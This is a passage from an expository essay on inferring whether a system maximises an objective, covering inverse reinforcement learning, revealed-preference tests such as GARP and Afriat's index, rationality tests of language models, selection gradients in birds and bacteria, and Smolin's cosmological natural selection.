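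People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone.

### Kalman's inverse problem

If the observer limits the possible objectives in advance, some behaviour may be optimal for none of them. In 1964, for example, the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which control rules are optimal for some objective of a simple form.

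Let x be the distance of some quantity from its target, and let u be the push that a controller applies. The distance changes at the rate x' = ax + bu, where b is positive. The controller follows the rule u = −kx, with gain k, so it pushes back harder as the distance grows. The objective is to minimise the total over time of qx² + ru², where q is the weight on being off target and r is the weight on pushing. Both weights are constant, with q ≥ 0 and r > 0.

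Under this rule, x shrinks to zero as long as bk is greater than a. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is then

(q + rk²) / (2(bk − a))

The gain k is optimal when the derivative of this expression with respect to k is zero, which gives q = rk(k − 2a/b). So an observer who sees k can calculate the weight q that would make it optimal. If q is negative, no cost function of the permitted form makes the behaviour optimal.

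Take a = b = r = 1, so that x runs away from the target if nobody pushes. A gain of 3 gives q = 3 × (3 − 2) = 3. As a check, with q = 3, gains of 2, 3 and 4 cost 3.50, 3.00 and 3.17. A gain of 1.5 also brings x back to the target, but it gives q = −0.75. Every gain between 1 and 2 is like this: the controller does its job, but not in a way that is optimal for any permitted cost. (The boundary case, k = 2, is the cheapest way of getting back to the target when being off target costs nothing.)

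A controller with a gain of 1.5 therefore fails a test that the twitching robot could never fail. Passing, however, is only weak evidence of optimisation. A gain chosen at random between 1 and 11 would be optimal for some permitted cost nine times out of ten. A real optimiser always passes, so the likelihood ratio in favour of optimisation is only 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. An observer who had predicted q = 3 and then measured a gain of 3.00 would have much stronger evidence.

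The same restriction can rule out almost nothing for a different system. If a = −1, x returns to the target by itself, and the formula becomes q = k(k + 2), which is positive for every positive gain. Any controller that pushes x toward the target is then optimal for some permitted cost function. The restriction is also a choice. An observer who allowed negative values of q could say that the earlier controller with a gain of 1.5 has an objective that rewards being off target, and that 1.5 is the best of the gains that still bring x back.

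### The path of a thrown ball

A restricted objective can predict behaviour exactly even when nothing is choosing or selecting. In physics, the *action* of a thrown ball is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole flight. Among all the paths that start and finish at the same places and times, the ball takes the one with the least action.

Suppose someone throws a one-kilogram ball straight up and catches it two seconds later at the same height. If the ball's height after t seconds is c × t(2 − t) metres, it rises c metres. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, the action is (4/3)(c² − 10c). This is −32 if the ball rises 4 or 6 metres. The lowest possible value is −33.3, when the ball rises 5 metres, as a real ball does.

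This objective, the action, is not trivial, because its formula was fixed before the throw, it ranks paths that the ball did not take, and it works for every other throw too (ignoring air resistance). But the ball doesn't compare paths, and no selection process removed balls that took paths with more action. Newton's law, which gives the ball's acceleration at each moment from the force on it, produces the same path, and the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. So a successful prediction from an objective does not by itself show that any process selected the outcome for its score. The true path also does not always have the least action. For a weight on a spring, followed for more than half of a full oscillation, the true path only makes the action *stationary*, meaning that small changes to the path leave the action almost unchanged, and some other paths have less action.

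Different formulas can also pick out the same path. If a physicist adds the rate of change of any function of position and time to the formula, the action of every path between the same endpoints changes by the same amount, so the ranking of the paths doesn't change. Rewards can be altered in a very similar way without changing which behaviour is optimal.

### Narrowing the set of rewards

Consider a rat in a box with two levers. The left lever brings it to food and the right lever brings nothing. Let the discount factor be 0.9, and compare two rewards:

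| | Reward for pulling the left lever | Reward for eating | Value of left | Value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rat likes food | 0 | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| The rat likes the left lever | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Each lever has the same value under both rewards, so the rewards predict the same behaviour, and watching the rat in this box for longer would not distinguish them. In general, an observer can choose any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward at each step. Over a whole history these additions cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the system's behaviour cannot change. Researchers call this *potential shaping*.

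Most recent results assume that the system is a noisy maximiser, which chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value divided by the noise level. Under this assumption, the frequency of mistakes shows how much more the system values one action than another. If a rat pulls the left lever nine times as often as the right, it must value the left more, by ln 9, or about 2.2, times the noise level. This rules out a reward of zero, under which the rat would pull both levers equally often. Trivial rationalisations are still possible, because with the noise level set to 1, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's observed probability reproduces any such behaviour exactly.

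*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes what remains unknown, crediting the result partly to a 2021 paper by Cao and co-authors. If rewards can depend on both states and actions, behaviour in one known environment determines them only up to potential shaping, however much data there is. Restricting rewards to depend only on the state rules out the liking for the left lever, and in some environments it lets the observer find the reward up to an added constant. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, and adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards in situations that have no chance of arising.

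Changing the environment can help distinguish between objectives that more data from the same environment cannot. If the right lever now brings food instead of the left, a rat that likes food should switch to the right lever, while a rat that likes the left lever should stay with it. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Amin and Singh argued in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) removes all ambiguity about the reward except for rescaling it or adding a constant, which are harmless.

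As few as two environments may be enough to resolve the ambiguity, if their dynamics differ sufficiently. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs of this and gives a method for choosing which environments to observe. The method first tries each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments.

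Sometimes the observer doesn't need the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that observing a system in environments with sufficiently different (linearly independent) dynamics guarantees a reward that carries over to new environments, even if part of it remains unknown. It also describes a way to find the reward exactly, but this requires the observer to know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state, which is already a good deal of knowledge about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with rewards that vary over time and, from the many that fit, selects ones that change rarely or combine only a few features. This helps if the real reward has that form, which the behaviour can't confirm.

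All of these methods depend on what the observer assumes about the system. Villin and colleagues assume that the system is optimal apart from a known level of noise, and calculate that departures from this assumption add error in proportion to their size. The observer also has to know what the system believes. A rat that keeps pulling the left lever after the swap may like the lever, or may not have noticed the change. Changing the environment doesn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because a rat that hated food and always did the opposite of what it wanted would switch levers too.

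## What can a record of choices show about maximisation?

An observer with Eve's shopping receipts knows both what she bought and what she could have bought, because the prices and her budget define the feasible set. Economists use this to test whether she maximises an objective, without knowing the objective or the highest value it could have reached. This approach, called *revealed preference*, assumes that Eve's objective stays the same from one purchase to the next and that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that the second assumption excludes a constant objective, which would fit any purchases.

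### Two baskets of fruit

Suppose that on Monday apples cost $2 each and pears $1, and Eve spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 pears. On Tuesday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and she spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 pears.

On Monday, Tuesday's basket would have cost only $8. Eve could have bought it and spent the other $2 on more fruit, so if she maximises anything that rises with more fruit, Monday's basket must be worth more to her. But on Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost $8, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's basket must be worth more. No single objective can rank each basket above the other. The observer has therefore ruled out every objective that rises with more fruit, without guessing at a particular one or working out the best basket for either day.

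If Eve had instead bought 6 apples and 2 pears on Tuesday, also for $10, there would be no contradiction. She couldn't have afforded that basket on Monday, when it cost $14, so the observer can't infer from her choice on Monday how she ranks the two baskets.

With more receipts, a contradiction can run through a chain of baskets. Let pₜ be the list of prices on day t and xₜ the basket Eve bought, so that pₜ·xₛ is what the basket from day s would have cost on day t. Eve reveals a preference for xₜ over xₛ, written xₜ R xₛ, if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ. The preference is strict, written xₜ P xₛ, if pₜ·xₛ < pₜ·xₜ. The *Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference*, or GARP, says that purchases must never form a cycle of this kind:

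x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ and xₖ P x₁

If a chain of revealed preferences leads from one basket to another, Eve must not have bought the second basket when the first was strictly cheaper.

A maximiser obviously obeys this axiom, since otherwise some basket would have to be worth more than itself. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. According to Afriat's theorem, these four statements about a finite set of purchases are equivalent:

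- Some objective rationalises the purchases, and under it a small change can always make a basket better.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜpₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of days s and t.
- An objective that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing rationalises the purchases.

In the third statement, uₜ is the value of the basket from day t, and λₜ is roughly the value of an extra dollar on that day. For Eve's contradictory baskets, the statement requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

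For the consistent pair of baskets, u₁ = 0, u₂ = 3 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 work. The proof shows how to turn these numbers into an objective, in which the value of a apples and b pears is the smaller of 2a + b − 10 and a + 2b − 7. The basket Eve bought on Monday has a value of 0, the highest of any basket she could afford that day. Her Tuesday basket has a value of 3, again the highest she could afford. The observer can therefore construct an objective from two receipts, though it is only one of many that would fit.

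Because the theorem holds in both directions, no further test of the same choices could reject maximisation once they have satisfied the axiom, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. An observer who wants to know more would need to observe different choices.

A failure doesn't show that Eve optimises nothing, since she may have changed her tastes overnight. Or suppose she must spend a $10 voucher in full and wants to carry home as few pieces of fruit as possible. She buys 5 apples on Monday and 5 pears on Tuesday. Both choices are optimal, but she fails the test because each basket would have cost only $5 on the other day. The test rejects only objectives that rise with more fruit.

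### How bad is a contradiction?

Almost everyone slips occasionally, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how serious the contradictions are. The observer counts Eve as preferring one basket to another only if she bought the first when the second would have cost at most a fraction e of what she spent. *Afriat's efficiency index* is the largest e at which no contradictions remain. Each of Eve's original baskets would have cost $8 on a day when she spent $10, so her index is 0.8. With the voucher, it is 0.5.

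Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, interpret an index of 0.8 to mean that a person wastes up to 20% of the budget. This is right if Eve has the objective that best fits her purchases, but she may have wasted far more if she has a different one. If she cares only about pears, for example, she bought 2 on Monday when she could have bought 10. Whatever increasing objective she has, she could have done just as well with $8 or less on at least one of the two days. The index therefore gives a minimum for the waste on her worse day, although nobody knows her optimum.

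Economists use this index more than any other, but Andrews notes that it can equal 1 even when the choices break the axiom, if two baskets cost exactly the same on some day. The *money pump index* avoids this by measuring what a trader could earn from the contradiction. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket for $8 on the day before Eve wanted it and sell it to her for $10, for a profit of 20% of everything she spends. However, a tiny change in what she buys can make this index jump.

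### The test for firms

The observer knows Eve's feasible set but not her objective. An observer of a firm that supposedly maximises profit knows the objective, but usually can't tell what else the firm could have produced. A similar test works if the firm could have carried out each of its observed plans on either occasion, and if its output doesn't affect prices.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the prices on two occasions, and let y₁ and y₂ be what the firm produced, with inputs counted as negative amounts. A firm that maximised profit both times must have earned at least as much from each plan as the other plan would have earned at the same prices. Adding the two inequalities gives the test:

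p₁·y₁ ≥ p₁·y₂ and p₂·y₂ ≥ p₂·y₁

(p₂ − p₁)·(y₂ − y₁) ≥ 0

So when each product's price change is multiplied by its output change, the sum of the results must not be negative. The bakery earned $10 from three trays of cakes at $3 a tray and half a tray of bread at $2 a tray. If the price of cakes rises to $4 and the bakery switches to two trays of cakes and one of bread, the sum is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0.5 = −1, so the bakery fails the test. It now earns $10, when its old plan would have earned $13. Without knowing anything about the bakery's oven, an observer can conclude that its profit is at least $3 below the best possible.

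Checking the two inequalities separately is better than checking only the sum. If prices stay at $3 and $2 and the bakery raises its bread from half a tray to a whole one, the sum is zero, which counts as a pass. But the first inequality fails, since the first plan earned $10 and the second would have earned $11. (If the bakery bought a second oven in between, it may have maximised profit both times and the test doesn't apply.)

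A bakery that makes the same things every day, whatever the prices, always passes both versions of the test, even if its profits are terrible, because there is never a second plan to compare with the first.

### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 the economist Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random among the baskets that use up their budget. Suppose that a large crowd of shoppers does this, each with $10. When apples cost $2, a shopper can buy anything from 0 to 5 of them, so the average is 2.5. When apples cost $1, the average is 5. The crowd buys fewer apples when they cost more, as economic theory predicts for most goods, although nobody in it is maximising anything. In fact, its average purchases are exactly those of a shopper who maximises the number of apples times the number of pears, because that shopper also spends half the budget on each. An observer who saw only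 the averages would find perfect consistency with GARP. (Economists later found a similar effect in markets whose traders bid at random.)

The purchases of a single random shopper are more revealing, because they can be inconsistent with each other. In 1987, Stephen Bronars measured how often they are. A test's *power* is the probability that it rejects a chooser who isn't maximising. A true maximiser always passes, so a pass favours maximising over random choice by a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − power).

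The power of Eve's two-day test turns out to be very low. A random basket on Monday would have been cheaper on Tuesday only if it contained more than 3⅓ apples out of a possible 5, which has a probability of one third. The corresponding probability for Tuesday's basket is also one third. A contradiction needs both, so a random shopper fails one time in nine. If Eve keeps shopping at Monday's and Tuesday's prices in turn, the test improves:

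| Purchases | Probability that a random shopper passes | Likelihood ratio for maximising over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 25% | 4.1 |
| 24 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 50 | 0.008% | 12,600 |

Which prices Eve faces matters as much as how many purchases she makes. If prices stayed the same and only her budget changed, no two baskets could be inconsistent with each other, so even a thousand receipts could not test whether she maximises.

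In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare a shopper whose purchases on ten grocery trips pass a test for maximisation to a student who passes a ten-question exam by guessing. They prove that observing purchases at enough randomly sampled prices will reveal any departure of a given size from maximisation, provided that small price changes lead to only small changes in purchases. The number of observations needed depends on how small those changes in purchases are, which they acknowledge an analyst may find hard to determine.

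Comparison with a random shopper is also a weak test. Someone who always spends half the budget on each fruit, spends it all on apples, or buys equal numbers of both will satisfy GARP at all prices without comparing baskets. The likelihood ratio between a shopper who weighs up every basket and one who follows such a rule stays at 1 after any number of purchases. Some economists therefore use a more realistic baseline, in which simulated shoppers draw from real people's choices, but this doesn't rule out a fixed rule either.

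Most people fail a powerful test of GARP. Dembo and colleagues analysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three assets that paid out in different events. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP exactly. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, use the same data and report an average efficiency index of 0.870. They also warn, citing work by Nitsch and co-authors, that the index is very sensitive to experimental design.

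### Testing language models

Language models suit these tests because they can answer many budget problems for little money. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 problems in which it divided 100 points between two goods. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas they tested, higher than that of people in a parallel experiment, but its scores depended on how they worded the problems.

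*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of these tasks with four newer models. In the risk task, a model divides points between two accounts that are equally likely to be the only one that pays out. In the social task, it divides them between itself and another player. Each model worked through 25 budgets 100 times. The table gives the average efficiency index for the risk task, then for the social task.

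| Model | One problem at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

In comparable experiments, people's average scores ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 on risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 on the social task. Wang and colleagues also simulated 100 agents that chose at random. These agents scored significantly lower than all four models did in the first column, so the models were not choosing at random. The models' scores are not comparable with the 0.870 from the experiment with three assets, because that experiment had twice as many budgets and an extra good.

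The two smaller models became much less consistent when they had to answer all 25 problems at once, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that this format leaves less room for step-by-step reasoning. If these models have a stable objective, the format of the question strongly affects how well they follow it. The drop under multiple choice is harder to interpret because the models had only 21 options for each budget, and Dziewulski and colleagues note that even a perfect maximiser can break GARP when goods come only in whole units. The two larger models still scored at least 0.994 with the same 21 options, so the limited options probably aren't the main cause.

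Telling the models to act as someone of a particular age, sex or occupation did not significantly affect their consistency. But Andrews cites a 2025 paper by Wen in which roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert" made models considerably less consistent.

Researchers have also tested simpler kinds of consistency. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 mostly avoided circular preferences. The exceptions were all versions trained for chat. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between assets with different average returns and risks. The models ranked assets almost perfectly consistently and rarely picked one that was clearly worse. But how strongly a model favoured an asset could change if the asset was moved in the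 list or if a third asset that nobody should want was added. These shifts mattered mainly when two assets were nearly tied, so a test that used only easy choices would have missed them.

Buchanan and Foster could inspect the internal workings of some of the models. A language model answers "A" or "B" by computing a score for each letter. They show that it picks exactly as a noisy maximiser would, with the scores as its utilities. This is true of every model that picks its words this way, even one that answers nonsense, so the evidence of stable preferences comes instead from whether the scores stay consistent when the question changes.

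### Consistent choices without a stored objective

In the social task, a model that kept every point for itself and a model that gave every point away would both score 1, because the index measures only whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Andrews similarly points out that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and values.

A perfect score also doesn't show that a model stores a utility function. A model that always split its points equally would behave as if it maximised the product of the two payoffs, but it would need to store only the number 50. Two models behaved similarly in other games that Wang and colleagues ran. GPT-4o always gave away exactly half of its money, and DeepSeek-V3 always put half of its money into a shared pot.

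We can test whether a ranking does more than summarise choices by checking whether it predicts other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a utility to each outcome. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the models chose very consistently.

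They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. If the rankings worked as motives, the models should have written better for the outcomes they ranked high. A panel of other language models, which weren't told what had been promised, preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%.

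The models were capable of better work, since the panel preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but that explanation doesn't fit another result well. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the panel preferred that entry to one with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, so what the prompt promised could affect the writing. However, Zhou and Ackerman had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, and such training could lower the quality of the work even if the models didn't rank outcomes. The null result is good evidence that these rankings have little influence on how hard a model tries at writing, but they may still influence behaviour closer to the original choices, such as advice about where to donate.

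## Can small departures from the actual state show that it is a maximum?

The tests on shopping receipts work because Eve faces different prices on different days. A great tit laying eggs faces no prices, but a biologist can name an objective in advance, such as the number of young that survive. The biologist can then compare the clutch the bird laid with slightly larger and smaller ones. If every small change makes the outcome worse, the clutch is at a local maximum. The biologist can show this without knowing the highest number of survivors any great tit could achieve.

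Suppose a system is at x and its objective is f(x). After a small change h, the objective is approximately

f(x + h) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)h + ½f″(x)h²

where f′ is the slope and f″ the curvature. If the slope is positive, a small enough increase in x improves the outcome, and if it is negative, a small enough decrease does. At a maximum the slope must therefore be zero, and if the curvature is negative, a small change in either direction makes things worse. This holds only for an interior maximum, which is one that isn't pressed against a limit of the feasible set. The bakery's best plan stops at three trays of cakes because the sugar runs out, and its profit is still rising at that point.

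When a system has several traits, changing them one at a time isn't enough to show that its state is a maximum. For example, if the objective is −x² − y² + 3xy and the system is at x = y = 0, changing x or y alone by h lowers the objective by h², but raising both by h increases it by h².

The effects of small changes are also hard to measure. Near a peak, halving the change divides the loss by four, and detecting a loss a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many observations. The effects of larger changes are easier to detect, but they reveal less about the slope at the actual state.

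### Selection gradients

In *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (1983), the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to estimate the slope and curvature from animals that already differ. Let w be an animal's fitness, such as its number of surviving offspring, divided by the population's average. Let z be the size of a trait, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The biologist then fits the curve

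w ≈ a + βz + ½γz²

The numbers β and γ are *selection gradients*. If β = 0.02 and γ = −0.20, the curve peaks at z = −β/γ = 0.1, so the average animal is a tenth of a standard deviation from the best value. The method also handles several traits at once, so if long-winged birds also tend to have long legs, it can separate the effect of the wings from that of the legs.

If most populations were at peaks, γ should usually be negative. *The Strength of Phenotypic Selection in Natural Populations* (Kingsolver and colleagues, 2001) collected more than 2,500 estimates of selection from 63 field studies and found that γ was positive about as often as it was negative. The median size was 0.16 for β and 0.10 for γ. With a slope of 0.16 and a curvature of −0.10, the peak would be 1.6 standard deviations from the average animal. These results give little support to the idea that wild populations are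 usually at peaks, though most of the studies had too few animals to measure curvature well.

Selection gradients also have a weakness that a larger sample won't fix. They compare different individuals, and whatever makes an animal's trait larger may also make the animal more successful. For example, a well-fed bird may lay more eggs and raise more young, even if the extra eggs aren't the reason it raises more.

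### Do great tits lay too few eggs?

*Optimizing Great Tit Clutch Size in a Fluctuating Environment* (Boyce and Perrins, 1987) analysed 4,489 clutches laid by great tits in Wytham Wood, near Oxford, between 1960 and 1982. The average clutch had 8.53 eggs, but clutches of 12 produced the most surviving young. If the objective is the average number of survivors, most pairs seem to have laid too few eggs.

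Boyce and Perrins suggested that large clutches do especially badly in bad years. A family line grows by multiplication, so bad years can outweigh a higher average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line laying 12 eggs multiplies by 1.8 in a good year and by 0.4 in a bad one, while a line laying 9 multiplies by 1.2 and 0.9. The larger clutch has the better average, 1.10 against 1.05. But after one year of each kind, the first line has shrunk to 0.72 times its original size, while the second has grown to 1.08 times. On this account, the birds were close to a maximum of long-run growth rather than of average survivors.

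Pettifor, Perrins and McCleery (1988), in *Individual Optimization of Clutch Size in Great Tits*, tested a different explanation, that pairs differ in how many young they can raise. They moved offspring between nests in the same wood, so that some pairs had more to raise than they had laid and others had fewer. Pairs had the most young survive to join the breeding population when they raised the number they had originally laid.

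Both results can be true. Suppose a pair with a poor territory does best with 7 eggs and a pair with a rich one does best with 11. If each pair lays its best number and the larger clutch leaves more survivors, a curve of survivors against clutch size would slope upwards, although neither pair would gain by laying more. The experiment is the better local test because it changes the number of young while leaving the parents and their territory the same.

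Moving offspring between nests isn't quite the same as laying more eggs, though, because the parents don't have to produce the extra young. Visser and Lessells (2001) therefore compared great tits that had to raise two extra chicks with others that also had to incubate the extra eggs, or to lay and incubate them. Fitness was lowest among the females that had to do all three. An experimenter who leaves out some of the ways a change reduces fitness can wrongly conclude that an animal is below its maximum.

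### A peak predicted in advance

In *Optimality and Evolutionary Tuning of the Expression Level of a Protein*, Dekel and Alon (2005) studied the proteins that let the bacterium *E. coli* feed on the sugar lactose. Making these proteins slows growth, but having them speeds it up when lactose is available. Dekel and Alon measured the two effects separately.

To measure the cost, Dekel and Alon used a chemical that switches on the genes for the proteins but provides no food. To measure the benefit, they added lactose in different amounts. If Z is the amount of protein, with 1 as the normal fully switched-on level, and L is the concentration of lactose in millimolar, their results fit these formulas for the change in growth rate:

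- Cost: 0.02Z / (1 − Z/1.8)
- Benefit: 0.17Z × L / (L + 0.4)

At a lactose concentration of 0.6, the formulas give the following figures.

| Amount of protein | Benefit | Cost | Net gain in growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 0.9 | 9.2% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| 1.0 | 10.2% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| 1.1 | 11.2% | 5.7% | 5.6% |

The normal amount is almost exactly the best one here, and changing it by 10% in either direction lowers growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. This peak would be hard to find by comparing slightly different bacteria, but Dekel and Alon could calculate it from the two curves.

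The formulas also predict the best amount at other lactose concentrations. It is zero without lactose, about 0.42 at a concentration of 0.1 and about 1.16 at 5. Dekel and Alon grew populations at different concentrations, keeping the genes switched on chemically so that the bacteria couldn't adjust the amount without evolving. Within several hundred generations, the populations had evolved to about the predicted amounts.

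As with the power law for bacterial fitness, the prediction came first, so its success is strong evidence. It also held despite a mistake about the mechanism. Eames and Kortemme (2012) found that most of the reduction in growth comes from the activity of the protein that carries lactose into the cell, not from making proteins. Dekel and Alon had measured the total reduction, so their prediction didn't depend on its cause.

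### Counting black holes in other universes

In 1992, the physicist Lee Smolin proposed a theory that predicts the effect of small changes to the constants of physics, although nobody can make such changes. The theory, *cosmological natural selection*, assumes that the matter collapsing inside each black hole rebounds and becomes a new universe, whose constants differ from its parent's by small random amounts. Universes that make many black holes therefore have many offspring with similar constants. After enough generations, almost every universe should be near a local maximum of the number of black holes. Smolin (1994) concluded in *The fate of black hole singularities* that almost every small change to the constants should reduce the number of black holes or leave it the same.

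A physicist has to calculate the effect of each change instead of observing it. For example, neutrons are slightly heavier than protons, by 1.29 MeV (a unit of particle mass). If they were lighter than protons by more than about 7 MeV, the early universe would have been mostly neutrons. Clouds of neutrons cool slowly because they contain few electrons to radiate heat away, so fewer galaxies would have formed, and therefore fewer stars and black holes. Smolin found clear arguments that at least seven small changes to the roughly 20 constants would reduce the number of black holes, and he knew of no change that would increase it.

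The neutron example involves a large change, though. It shows that the number of black holes eventually falls in that direction, but the number could rise first. *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes* (Smolin, 1997) predicts that the first significant change in any direction must be a decrease. To check this, a physicist needs to know how the number changes between the actual value and the drop. Changing the constants one at a time also can't rule out an increase from changing two together, and 20 constants make 190 pairs.

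### The heaviest neutron star

One of Smolin's tests depends on an observation astronomers can make. When a massive star explodes, its core becomes a neutron star, or a black hole if the core is too heavy. The lower the maximum mass of a neutron star, the more cores should become black holes.

According to the physicists Hans Bethe and Gerald Brown, the maximum mass of a neutron star depends on the mass of a particle called the strange quark. If the quark's mass is below some critical value, particles called kaons build up inside the star and make it easier to crush, so the maximum is only about 1.5 times the mass of the Sun. Above the critical value, the maximum is almost certainly more than 2 times the mass of the Sun. The strange quark has little effect on how stars form, so a universe at a maximum of black hole production should have a strange quark lighter than the critical value. A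 heavy enough neutron star would show that the quark is heavier than that, and that a lighter one would have produced more black holes.

The mass that would count against the theory has changed over time. In 1997 Smolin wrote that 2.5 solar masses would certainly refute it, and that any mass above 1.5 would trouble someone fully confident in Bethe and Brown's figure. Brown, Lee and Rho (2008), in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection*, kept the maximum at about 1.5 and thought that a firm measurement of about 2 or more would be a serious obstacle to the theory. They had reason for caution, because astronomers had recently cut their estimate of one star's mass from 2.1 to 1.26.

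Then astronomers measured a neutron star at 1.97 solar masses. Smolin (2012), in *A perspective on the landscape problem*, explained that he had first used a figure of 1.6, but that calculations for stars containing kaons gave a range of maxima up to 2. He therefore changed the prediction to a maximum below 2, which left the new star "just inside". He had good reason to follow the nuclear physics, but the looser prediction was a weaker test, because a maximum of 1.99, unlike one of 1.5, would hardly differ from the ordinary maximum of just over 2.

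Later measurements have lowered the estimated mass of that star, J1614-2230, to 1.908 ± 0.016 solar masses, the value that *Strange quark star I* (2026) gives. Fonseca and colleagues (2021) measured a heavier star, J0740+6620, at 2.08 ± 0.07 by timing its pulses. The heaviest known is J0952-0607, for which Romani (2025), in *PSR J0952-0607*, cites an earlier estimate of 2.35 ± 0.17. If the errors follow a bell curve, that estimate gives a probability of about 98% that the star is above 2 solar masses, and about 19% that it is above 2.5.

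Romani cautions that such estimates are less clean than those from timing because they rely on modelling the light of a companion star. Astronomers once estimated the mass of B1957+20, another star of this kind, at 2.40 solar masses, but *Multiwavelength observations of a new black-widow millisecond pulsar PSR J1544-2555* (2025) reports that they have since lowered the estimate. Some objects are heavier, including one of 2.59 solar masses that astronomers detected through gravitational waves, but that one may be a black hole.

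So the prediction of a maximum below 2 solar masses is probably false, but nobody has clearly found a neutron star of 2.5 solar masses, and perhaps nobody ever will. Universe Today's *How Heavy Can a Neutron Star Get?* describes calculations that put the maximum between 2.2 and 2.3. If they are right, the strange quark could be on the wrong side of its critical value without any neutron star ever reaching the 2.5 solar masses that Smolin was certain would refute his theory.

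In *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes*, Bramante and Raj (2024) accept that the theory has arguably failed its original tests, taken at face value, but doubt that the tests were good. Astronomers see few objects between 2 and 5 solar masses in certain double stars. If exploding stars rarely leave anything in that range, the maximum mass of a neutron star may hardly affect the number of black holes. When researchers calculate the effects of a change instead of testing them by experiment, a prediction may fail because the calculation is wrong.

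Bramante and Raj also argue that small changes are a bad test in general. They cite an experiment in which biologists added eggs to some kestrel clutches and removed eggs from others, and the number of grandchildren fell in both cases. But this experiment is itself a test by small changes, and the kestrels passed it. It shows that biologists should count grandchildren instead of eggs. Counting black holes would mislead in a similar way if a change that produced more of them made the resulting universes less fertile. Smolin assumes, however, that the constants change too little in one generation to affect the number of black holes much, so the offspring of a fertile universe should be about as fertile as their parent.

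### Vilenkin's objection

In 2006 the physicist Alexander Vilenkin argued that one small change would produce more black holes. The cosmological constant, written Λ, is the energy of empty space, and it makes the universe expand faster and faster. In the far future, when the universe is almost empty, quantum fluctuations should still occasionally create a black hole. Vilenkin, in *On cosmic natural selection*, gives the rate for a black hole of mass M as roughly

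exp(−M/T), with T = √(Λ/3) / 2π

The rate is tiny, at most about exp(−10⁶¹) in the natural units of quantum gravity, but space would keep expanding forever, so these black holes would eventually outnumber all those that stars had made. Raising Λ by 2% raises T by about 1%, which multiplies the rate by about exp(10⁵⁹). The actual value of Λ would then be far from a maximum.

Vilenkin acknowledged that he had to compare rates instead of totals, because every universe of this kind makes infinitely many black holes. He also acknowledged that the energy of empty space might fade before any of these black holes appeared.

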